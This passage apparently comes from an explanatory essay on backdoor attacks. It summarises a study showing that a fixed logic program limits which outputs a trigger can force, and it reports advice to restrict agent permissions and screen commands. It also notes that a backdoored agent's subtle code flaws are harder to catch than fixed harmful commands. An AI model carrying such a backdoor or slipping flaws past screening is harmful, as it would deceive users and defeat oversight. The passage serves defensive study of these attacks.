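Even if the trigger reaches the model, the rest of the system may block the answer the attacker wants. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, studied systems in which a neural network interprets an image and a fixed logic program computes the final answer. Suppose the network reads one handwritten digit and the program adds 5 to it. The answer is then between 5 and 14, so no trigger can make the system output 3. The network can still learn the trigger, and the program does much less to stop an attacker who chooses 9 as the target or only wants wrong answers.

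An agent's commands can pass through a similar check. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions, requiring human approval for risky commands and screening commands before they run. Such a check can work without recognising the trigger or finding the poison, but it has to recognise the harmful command. A fixed command like the one in their experiment is easier to recognise than a subtle flaw that a backdoored agent writes into a program.
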